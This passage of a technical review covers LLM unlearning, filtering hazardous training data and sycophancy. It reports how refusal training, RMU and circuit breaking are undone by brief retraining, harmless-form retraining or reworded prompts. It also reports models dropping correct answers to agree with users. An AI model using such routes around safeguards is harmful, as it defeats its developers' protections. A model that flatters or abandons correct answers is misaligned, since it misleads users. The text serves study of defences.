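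Rectification raises a different problem. Developers could train the model to state that Holmen has no murder conviction, but it could still falsely claim that he committed fraud or has an illness. Replacing a private detail with a false one, as Ha and colleagues do, may protect the person, but it means deliberately training the model to output inaccurate personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the legal requirement of accuracy, even when the person has asked for the change.

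A more general correction could change the model's behaviour so that it declines to state facts about private individuals unless it has retrieved a source for them. This would protect people who have never complained and give them a specific page to challenge if the source were wrong. A filter on one person's name is simpler, but it also blocks answers about everyone else with that name.

According to Jansen, whether a hallucination legally counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The false story about Holmen seems factual because it includes correct details about his home town and family, which also identify him as its subject.

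Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb* reports that, in one later test, the same question produced a neutral reply that described business owners with similar names and expressed uncertainty about whether they were the same person. A new filter, a web search or a newer model could explain the change, so it is not evidence that OpenAI erased anything from the original weights.

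## Whether unlearning removes knowledge or suppresses it

After unlearning, a model may have lost the targeted information or may only have stopped stating it. This uncertainty applies whether the target is one person's birthday or a whole area of biology.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning produces the model that retraining without the data would have given. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, write the training procedure as A, the training data as D and the records to delete as F. A deletion is exact if it returns

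A(D \ F)

which is the model trained on everything in D except F. When training involves chance, as it normally does, the deletion must produce each possible model as often as retraining would.

Approximate unlearning requires only that the model behave much like one retrained without the deleted text. Nearly all methods for large language models are approximate, because retraining takes too much computation, and most don't guarantee how close the match is. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) achieved exact deletion in models with up to 2.8 billion weights by recording the training run and replaying it without the deleted text. This saves a lot of computation if the text appeared late in training, but the replay covers nearly the whole run if the text was scattered throughout.

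Even exact unlearning removes only documents, so the retrained model will still contain a fact if another document states it. To remove dangerous abilities, developers therefore often work from examples of what the model should and shouldn't be able to do, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. These examples need not come from the model's training data.

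### The main objectives

Most methods fine-tune the model on two sets of text, one to forget and one to keep. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) give the general form:

total loss = forgetting loss + λ × retaining loss

The number λ sets how much weight the training gives to keeping other knowledge.

Gradient ascent uses log *p* as the forgetting loss, where *p* is the model's probability for the text to be forgotten. Training lowers this loss by making the text less likely. Because log *p* has no lower limit, training keeps pushing the probability down however low it already is, which can ruin the model's other abilities.

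Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as a rejected answer. With *r* as the text's current probability divided by its original probability, its loss can be written as

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where β is a positive constant. At the start *r* is 1, and the pressure to lower log *p* equals that of gradient ascent. With β set to 1, the pressure falls to 18% of that level once the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. This makes NPO less destructive.

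RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the activations *h* of a chosen layer:

loss = |*h*(forget text) − *cu*|² + α |*h*(keep text) − *h*₀(keep text)|²

Here *u* is a fixed random direction, *c* is a length, and *h*₀ is the original model's activations. The first term pushes activations on the unwanted topic towards a meaningless target. The second term, weighted by α, keeps other activations close to their original values.

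Ren and colleagues classify RMU as meant to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as meant to remove it. But they argue that gradient ascent also suppresses knowledge, because its loss only requires errors when the prompt contains the forgotten material, and a model can produce those errors by recognizing the material and blocking the answer. In an experiment they describe, activations for questions about forgotten authors moved far from those for questions about authors the model had never encountered. If the model had lost the information, the two sets of activations should have been similar.

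### Whether fast relearning proves that knowledge survived

The usual argument that unlearning suppresses knowledge is that the model stops answering after unlearning, but brief retraining restores the answers, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights.

A model that no longer outputs a piece of knowledge may still store it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that for any model, one can build another with identical outputs that still contains every internal feature of the original, connected to the output by weights of zero. No score based on outputs can distinguish the two. In practice, unlearning also seems to act mostly near the output. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that activations barely changed in the first two thirds of a model's layers.

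The last step of the argument is weaker, because retraining can also teach the model something new. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They used Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, a popular test with questions on 200 invented authors. Training Phi-1.5 on some multiple-choice questions based on TOFU significantly improved its accuracy on the others, although it had no forgotten knowledge to recover. The questions evidently share patterns that help with guessing.

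To separate recovery from new learning, researchers need a control model that never had the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and a control on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's output probabilities until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network trained from scratch to imitate the control learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. All three models behaved nearly the same before the Korean training, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage must have come from something left in its weights. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

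This is good evidence that the model kept something useful, but not that it kept any particular sentence. It could have kept a general grasp of Korean words and grammar, which would help it learn any Korean text faster. *Lost but not erased* (2026) shows that such an advantage can be small. Speech models relearned a lost language in 12.8% fewer training steps than controls that had previously learned a different one. The controls were needed to distinguish this advantage from ordinary learning.

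To make unlearning harder to reverse, Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then trained a new network to imitate the result. The new network relearned the unwanted skill much more slowly, because imitation passes on only what appears in the outputs. Another version uses less computation by adding random noise to the existing weights and repairing them by imitation. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained without the unwanted data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation needed to train that model. These experiments used very small models, though the method also improved resistance on a test of hazardous knowledge.

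### Testing facts left out of the retraining

The 2024 test by Deeb and Roger avoids re-teaching by retraining a model on some facts, 628 in each run, and scoring it on 157 others. They calculated

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models measured on the left-out facts after the same retraining. The rate of at least 88% for pretrained facts held for gradient ascent with a retaining loss, for RMU and for training on false answers, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its other accuracy.

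Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on random birth years for invented people, then tried to make it forget them. When they retrained the model on some of the birth years, its accuracy on the rest was at most 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. A control model that had never seen any of these people reached 31.2% after the same retraining, and guessing would give 25%. Unlearning may therefore have removed most of this information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. If so, tests such as TOFU, which first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be in practice.

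A low recovery rate means little unless the test can detect hidden facts. To check whether it can, Deeb and Roger taught birth years to the first half of a model's layers and then applied unlearning only to the second half, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years brought it back to 83%.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies the results of unlearning in two ways. Forgetting is reversible if brief retraining nearly restores accuracy on the forgotten data, and catastrophic if accuracy on the data to be kept also collapses. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic.

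They also measured how much unlearning changed the model internally. One measure, the mean PCA distance, uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in each layer along which the activations varied most before unlearning. It then averages, over all layers, how far unlearning shifted the activations along those directions.

The table shows results for Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion weights, after a long series of deletion requests. The model originally scored 78.9% on the text to be forgotten and 65.5% on the text to be kept. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights. "Selective" unlearning changes only the weights that matter most for forgetting. Each pair of figures gives the values before and after retraining. The distances are for the forgotten text.

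| Unlearning method | Learning rate | Retrained on | Forgotten text (%) | Kept text (%) | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000003 | Forgotten text | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 9.6 → 2.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | Forgotten text | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 11.5 → 1.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | Forgotten text | 0.0 → 2.1 | 0.0 → 1.8 | 133.2 → 104.6 |
| Selective | 0.00002 | Kept text | 37.8 → 46.9 | 55.9 → 58.3 | 11.8 → 9.0 |
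| Selective | 0.00004 | Unrelated text | 27.8 → 31.5 | 51.4 → 53.5 | 26.0 → 24.6 |

At the two lower learning rates, gradient ascent seemed to destroy the model, yet retraining repaired it. Some of this was new learning, because the retraining used the forgotten text and raised accuracy on it above the original level. But accuracy on the kept text also returned to almost its original level, although the retraining didn't include that text. Brief training could hardly have rebuilt so much from nothing. At the highest learning rate, the same amount of retraining had almost no effect, so a badly damaged model learned little from the data alone.

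Xu and colleagues describe the selective results as "seemingly irreversible". The "seemingly" is necessary because they retrained these models on kept or unrelated text, which is a milder test than retraining on the forgotten text. In their main experiments, which used other methods, retraining on as little as 10% of the forgotten text restored performance. The selective method also reduced the model's performance on the text it was supposed to keep by 10 to 14 percentage points.

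The same caution applies to the internal measure. Before retraining, the distance was 11.5 in a case that proved reversible and 11.8 in one that seemed irreversible, but the two models were retrained on different data. Distances can help predict recovery only when comparing models that undergo the same test, which is how Xu and colleagues recommend using them.

### Why harmless retraining brings answers back

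A model can recover unlearned answers when it is retrained on data that don't contain those answers. Earlier work attributed this to the retraining data sharing a topic with the unlearned text, as when text about Harry Potter's life led a model to recover an unlearned passage from the novels. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that shared sentence structure matters more.

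They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on TOFU and made it forget 10 of the 200 authors. They then tested whether it could again give those authors' full names, after retraining on one of two sets:

- The topic set asked other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born.
- The form set asked for full names, in similar wording, but about different authors.

The form set was more similar to the test questions than the topic set was, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.23 on a measure based on single-character edits. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the form set quickly restored the forgotten names, although it didn't contain them. The topic set restored nothing, even though the names appeared in its questions and answers.

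This result is harder to explain as new learning than a gain on a multiple-choice test would be. Yoon and colleagues counted an answer only if it contained the exact full name, and a model can't easily guess the name of an invented author, so the names must have come mostly from the weights.

Retraining can recover unlearned answers because unlearning suppresses some parts of an answer more than others. A typical answer begins "The full name of the author is" and ends with the name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the model's loss more on the standard opening than on the name. The forget set repeats the same phrasing, which directs training towards that opening. Retraining on questions of the same form makes the opening likely again, and the name follows. In this case, unlearning had mainly changed inference behaviour and left much of the stored content in place.

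Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the questions in the forget set before unlearning. The model then suppressed names and phrasing about equally, and after 50 unlearning steps, retraining on the form set no longer brought back any names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. Its answers about the remaining authors scored 0.41 for word overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.10 after ordinary unlearning. But rewording also halved the similarity between the forget set and the form set, so the retraining matched what the model had unlearned less closely, and the names may still be in the weights.

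### Why studies of rephrased questions disagree

Rewording a question is a weaker test than retraining, and published results conflict. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. One model scored 66.5% before unlearning and about 30% after unlearning with either RMU or another method, ELM. One kind of rewording raised the ELM version's score to 57.3%, but none changed the RMU version's score much, so a study that tested only one of these methods could have reached either conclusion, depending on the method.

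The results also depend on how strong the unlearning is. Four of the methods resisted rewording but also lowered the models' general ability, so the models may have failed partly because they had become worse at answering anything. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a general pattern in which existing methods either leave the knowledge recoverable or do too much damage to the model. Xu and colleagues found that prompts failed to revive models whose performance had collapsed, even where retraining succeeded.

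Evidence on whether the choice of model matters is mixed. Jang and colleagues saw little difference between three model families of similar size, while Ren and colleagues cite work in which larger models revealed more of the forgotten knowledge. The choice of prompts also matters, since Deeb and Roger mention carefully written prompts that extracted knowledge from RMU models.

Finally, the score depends on how researchers determine the model's answer. In Jang and colleagues' test, only 40% of the RMU model's replies were one of the four permitted letters, and about 40% of those were right. Counting every other reply as a random guess gives an overall score of about 31%, which hides some of the remaining knowledge. Feng and colleagues scored one unlearned model at 53.9% by comparing its probabilities for the four letters, but at 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. They found that prompt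 through an automatic search, which can introduce information. A similar search raised the score from 39.9% to 53.8% for a model that had never undergone unlearning.

Greedy decoding can hide knowledge that remains after unlearning. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that unlearning in one language may not carry over to others.

### What a developer can infer from a passed test

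If retraining fails to restore the answers, it shows only that this amount of retraining on this kind of data didn't recover them. The evidence for removal is stronger if the same test recovers facts from a model known to hide them, and if the developer has tried several learning rates and answer formats, but it still isn't proof. Deeb and Roger point out that their test could miss facts that a model hides separately, for example in different layers, because restoring some would not restore the rest.

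Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend comparing an unlearned model with several models retrained without the data. The retrained models may still do fairly well by using related knowledge, so zero isn't the right target score. An unlearned model that scores far below them has lost more than it should. Developers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model several times, so they usually rely on smaller controls or invented facts.

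Removal matters most when other people can change the weights. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and customers can do so indirectly if a company lets them fine-tune its model. Yoon and colleagues warn that such a company could block training data about the forbidden topic but would find it much harder to detect harmless data in the same form as the forgotten questions. A legal duty to erase someone's data may also require more than suppression.

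Suppression can be enough when outsiders can only send prompts to a model and the aim is to stop it from giving certain answers. Ren and colleagues accept this standard for many commercial uses. The developer then needs evidence that the suppression survives rewording, other languages and repeated sampling, but doesn't need to show that the knowledge is gone from the weights. The evidence applies only to the version tested. Fine-tuning on harmless data can bring answers back, and so can compressing the model, according to work that Xu and colleagues cite. After either change, the developer should repeat the tests before releasing the new version.

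## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers can filter hazardous material, such as the biology relevant to weapons, out of the training data so that they don't have to remove that knowledge from the model afterwards. This limits what the model knows, unlike refusal training, a more common safeguard that limits what the model says.

### Refusal as a habit laid over knowledge

A model may know a hazardous fact and refuse to state it, or lack the fact and try to answer anyway. Refusal training makes refusals more likely but leaves the hazardous facts in the weights. Du and colleagues, for example, switched off a model's refusals without adding any knowledge. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups refusal training with output filters because both restrict answers and leave the underlying ability intact.

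A company that keeps its weights private can add monitors and withdraw a model that causes trouble. Once the weights are public, anyone can train the refusals away and switch off the monitors, and the developer can't recall the copies. Safeguards are therefore hardest to maintain when weights are public, and most research on filtering training data concerns models of this kind.

### Filtering whole documents

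In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions, repeating a little of the remaining text to reach the same total. The models therefore differed mainly in the content of their training data.

The filter has two stages. The first flags any training document with at least two technical terms from a list, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on biology related to biological threats. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 examples classifies each flagged document as either about the hazardous topic or only sharing its vocabulary. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

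The strictest version skipped the classifier and deleted every document the term list flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a final phase of 50 billion tokens. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and deleted 4.96% of the documents there.

To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they kept only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second version, with 1,076 questions, the model scores each answer without seeing the others, and the most probable one, adjusted for length, counts as its choice.

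The filtered models did no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking. Like RMU, circuit breaking is applied after training. It pushes the activations for hazardous text away from their original pattern while preserving those for other text. Filtering caused no apparent loss on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, or on tests of common sense and reading.

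### Retraining the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the retraining throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much of it as the safeguards added after training did.

Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. The text taught nothing about hazardous biology, so the circuit-broken models must still have contained that knowledge. The same retraining did not change the filtered models' scores.

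In absolute terms, 305 million tokens is not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 training steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse this filter for less than $100 in computing costs. The protection therefore depends heavily on how hard that text is to obtain.

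### Hazardous text in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still find answers in a text it is given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models lacked the facts themselves but did well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit breaking covers this gap because it disrupts how the model processes the topic, wherever the information comes from. Combining it with filtering also gave better protection against prompts that contained 16 worked examples. The table shows which safeguards withstood four kinds of attack.

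| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| Long retraining on hazardous text | Mostly | No | Mostly |
| Hazardous text in the prompt | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraining, then hazardous text in the prompt | No | No | No |

The last row matters most for models with public weights, because an attacker can combine methods. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can already find the hazardous text may gain little from having a model repeat it.

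### A failed attempt to plant false biology

Training a model on false information about a dangerous subject might protect it more than leaving the subject out. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model rewrite the hazardous documents in two ways. One set contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically and repeatedly referred to high-school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the final phase of training.

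The false documents seemed to slow later retraining slightly, but gave no convincing advantage over filtering alone. They often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-biology test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text that sounded like biology helped the models exploit cues in the questions.

Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts using tens of thousands of varied synthetic documents about each fact. By contrast, rewriting papers one at a time produces many unrelated errors, which probably don't add up to a consistent false belief.

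### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Models can learn from even short passages. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

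Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A classifier labelled each token using the text before and after it, since a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to software. They then tried two methods. With loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict the medical tokens but still receives them as input. Removal also replaces each medical token in the input with a placeholder.

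Filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but harmed biology knowledge less. The advantage grew with model size, across models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. As models grow, filtered ones improve at medicine much more slowly than unfiltered ones, so the gap widens.

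The largest token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but kept their scores in subjects outside biology and medicine. When asked open questions about health, they still tried to answer. One reply called bone cysts a type of bacteria, and another listed cancer and heart disease among the possible causes of dry lips. Filtering removed the medical knowledge but not the tendency to guess, so a filtered model still needs training in when to abstain.

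Retraining the largest model to the level of an unfiltered model took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU. Relative to the same RMU baseline, it took 3 times as many tokens after loss masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

### Why refusal training still works

A model may not need to understand a topic to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary requests.

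They suggest that the model only has to separate text like its training data from text unlike it. Results from two probes support this. One probe could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. The other, which had to tell neurology from infectious disease, did much worse in filtered models. A filtered model can therefore recognize an unfamiliar area without reliably distinguishing the subjects within it, much as the models studied by Ferrando and colleagues had a signal for unknown names.

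This makes refusal possible, but a developer couldn't easily train the model to refuse questions about one filtered subject and answer questions about another. The result also depended on the filtering method. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, possibly because it had still seen medical words in the remaining pages, which would make unfamiliar text harder to distinguish from familiar text.

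Toxic language differs from dangerous knowledge because its words are also common in harmless text. Whether filtering can change propensities such as rudeness is a separate question.

### Confining a topic to removable weights

Every filter makes mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents only at a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it removes more useful text.

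Selective gradient masking, the method that Shilov and colleagues propose, keeps the hazardous text in the training data and controls which weights learn from it. Before training starts, they reserve a few weights in every layer for the unwanted topic. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as hazardous passes through the whole network, but changes only the reserved weights.
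- Text that is confidently labelled as harmless passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the other weights learn to work without them.
- All remaining text, including any hazardous text that the classifier missed, trains the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The method copes with missed labels because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialize in a topic, unlabelled text on that topic also tends to change mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring how strongly different texts affected each group of weights.

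They also measured how much knowledge leaked into the rest of the network. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted topic, and left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same share of Spanish text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. Larger models leaked less, though the largest in this test was still tiny.

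In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted topic. They compared their method, selective masking, with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Selective masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved knowledge of the neighbouring subjects better than the strict filter. It needed roughly 5% more computation to reach the same general ability as an unfiltered model. The table shows how much retraining it took to restore the original performance on biology.

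| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 |

Masking is therefore about as durable as filtering, and its main advantage is precision. Shilov and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small can't answer questions about dangerous topics reliably.

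Selective masking requires training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to existing mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many separate feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The paper's method, REX, adds eight experts to each layer, trains the router to send hazardous text to them, and lets that text update only the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts and uses a light form of RMU to clean up the remaining weights.

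On Qwen3.5, an open Alibaba model, this lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 83.2% to 32.4%, and on MMLU from 82.4% to 77.2%. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, WMDP-Bio accuracy rose to 42.8%, compared with 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. But Jin and colleagues did this fine-tuning with the extra experts in place and removed them afterwards. The result therefore shows that a developer can continue training without restoring much of the hazardous knowledge, but not whether an outsider could restore it by retraining the public version.

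### Whether missing information guarantees resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that teaching a model a topic may not be slow, even if its weights contain no information about that topic. The case for filtering against attackers assumes that it should be slow, because the attacker must start from nothing.

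They object that mutual information, the measure in Deeb and Roger's condition for complete removal, describes only what the weights or outputs reveal at release. How fast a model learns depends instead on how its outputs respond to small changes in the weights.

One of their examples is a model with two weights, *a* and *b*, that outputs

*a* × *b* × *x*

where *x* is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is *x* itself. If *a* is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. Suppose *b* is 1. With the squared-error loss ½(*ab* − 1)², the slope with respect to *a* is −1, so one training step of size 1 raises *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. If *b* is also 0, both slopes are zero and ordinary training never changes anything. The two models have the same outputs and the same lack of information, but one learns in a single step and the other never learns.

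In large models, too, different sets of weights can compute exactly the same answers. Rosati and colleagues changed the weights of the *Deep Ignorance* models in a way that kept their answers the same and took little compute, then retrained the models briefly on hazardous-biology questions. The filtered model now learned the training questions about as well as the unfiltered one. Another such change made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, although the unfiltered model still had all its earlier knowledge.

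Rosati and colleagues conclude from this that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* was an artifact of how the weights happened to be written. Their experiment supports a weaker claim, because the altered filtered model closed only a little over half of its gap with the unfiltered model on questions left out of the retraining. The retraining was also far shorter than the original 10,000 steps, with only three runs per condition. They say that filtering can still be useful and that their proof rules out only a guarantee based on information alone. Their objection does not affect the original test scores, since it concerns what happens after someone changes the weights.

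A developer could instead try to slow relearning directly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) remove medical documents from the ordinary training data but use some of them as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one step of gradient ascent makes the model less likely to produce medical text. For a model with about 1 billion weights, retraining to the unfiltered model's performance on medical papers took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. General text prediction got hardly any worse, but knowledge of biology declined somewhat more than with filtering alone.

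Both figures are much smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, well before it can answer questions about their content. Active suppression also helped more in larger models. The retraining needed after suppression was 3 times that needed after filtering alone in the smallest model, and 20 times in the largest. These figures are not a guaranteed minimum, because an attacker can alter the weights before retraining, as Rosati and colleagues did.

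### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and scientists use them to predict how proteins behave. Developers often release the models' weights and leave viral data out of training as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues tested this safeguard with models of 8 million to 3 billion weights, all based on a widely used design called ESM-2.

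Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The effect grew with model size, as it does in language models. The researchers also measured how well the models' predictions of mutation effects correlated with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way. Much of the damage was in a single virus family, on which the unfiltered models had been strongest, so an average over all viruses makes the effect look broader than it was.

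Retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80 of computing, even in the largest model. Larger models needed more tokens to recover and cost more to retrain. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend for text when they measured retraining as a share of the original training.

The cost is low because most protein sequences are in public databases, so an attacker doesn't have to collect specialist text. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest controlling access to the most sensitive data as well as to the models. They trained only one model per setting, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

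### Dual-use facts, reasoning and search

Much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Roland and colleagues give the example of vaccine manufacture, which requires some of the same knowledge as making biological weapons. A filter strict enough to stop a weapons developer may also hinder a vaccine researcher, and no threshold avoids this.

Roland and colleagues train a model with small separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language, and switch on only those a user has permission to use. In tests on models with up to 5 billion weights, a model with a module switched off performs much like one trained without that module's data. The method needs one training run, while training separate filtered models would take five. It works for a company that runs the model itself, but if the company published the weights with every module included, anyone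 could switch them all on.

A model might also work out a missing fact from others that remain. If a model knows that Ada is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, removing the statement that Ada is Carl's grandmother achieves little. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tests unlearning on relations between characters for this reason, checking whether the model can still infer a removed fact from the facts that support it. Filtering out a whole topic removes many of these supporting facts, but some will remain in material on related subjects.

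There is little evidence on how often models can rebuild knowledge left out of training. The strong models that Calderon and colleagues tested almost never worked out a fact they had not encoded, but those facts were chosen to be hard to guess. A laboratory method may be far easier to work out from general principles. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter. They add that a model reasoning through an unfamiliar topic would write more text for a monitor to inspect.

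The most immediate limit of filtering is that many current models can search for information left out of their training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for models with public weights, but recommends other layers of protection because a filtered model can still use hazardous text that a search tool supplies. It also notes that researchers don't yet know which training content produces which abilities.

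The same weakness can be useful to a company that controls access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users both a filtered model and a database of the missing material, and everyone else only the model. The company could then withdraw the knowledge from a user by closing that user's access to the database, without changing the model.

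## Sycophancy: agreeing against what the model knows

A sycophantic model favours the user's opinion, wishes or self-image over accuracy, whether the conversation is about dinosaurs or a family quarrel. Because sycophancy isn't tied to a subject, developers can't filter it out by subject, as they can with virology, where a classifier can recognize the relevant text.

### Dropping an answer, echoing an opinion and flattering

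Sycophancy is clearest when a model gives up a correct answer. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly says that Tyrannosaurus rex lived closer in time to humans than to Stegosaurus. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", the model apologises and says the opposite.

A model can also echo a user's opinion on a question with no agreed answer. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this in which users describe their background and beliefs, then ask which of two positions on politics, philosophy or language research the model supports. Another of its tests covers flattery, which includes direct praise and subtler ways of protecting a user's self-image. This test takes accounts of personal disputes from an online forum, retells each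 from the other person's side, and checks whether the model tells both people that they did nothing wrong.

Agreement alone is not sycophancy. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions: the user gives some cue, the model shifts towards the user, and the answer becomes worse as a result. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, make the distinction exact for factual questions. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y\* the correct answer, then

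sycophantic agreement: y = c and c ≠ y\*

genuine agreement: y = c and c = y\*

Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model replies, "You are brilliant. I think 18 − 12 = 5." The reply contains both sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise. If the user had claimed 6, the same praise would have come with genuine agreement.

### Why dropping a correct answer is a failure of behaviour

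The model answers a neutrally worded question correctly, then changes its answer when the user objects without giving evidence. Its weights stay the same throughout the conversation, so it could have stayed correct by keeping its first answer, without any new fact. By the counterfactual definition, the failure therefore lies in inference behaviour.

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) screened multiple-choice science questions to filter out lucky guesses. They kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still chose the right answer after they swapped that answer's letter, and separately its text, with each of the three wrong options. When the prompt stated that the user believed a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 32.8% of the questions it had passed. This count is generous because it includes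 every question where at least one of the three wrong options changed the model's answer, but lucky guesses can explain little of it.

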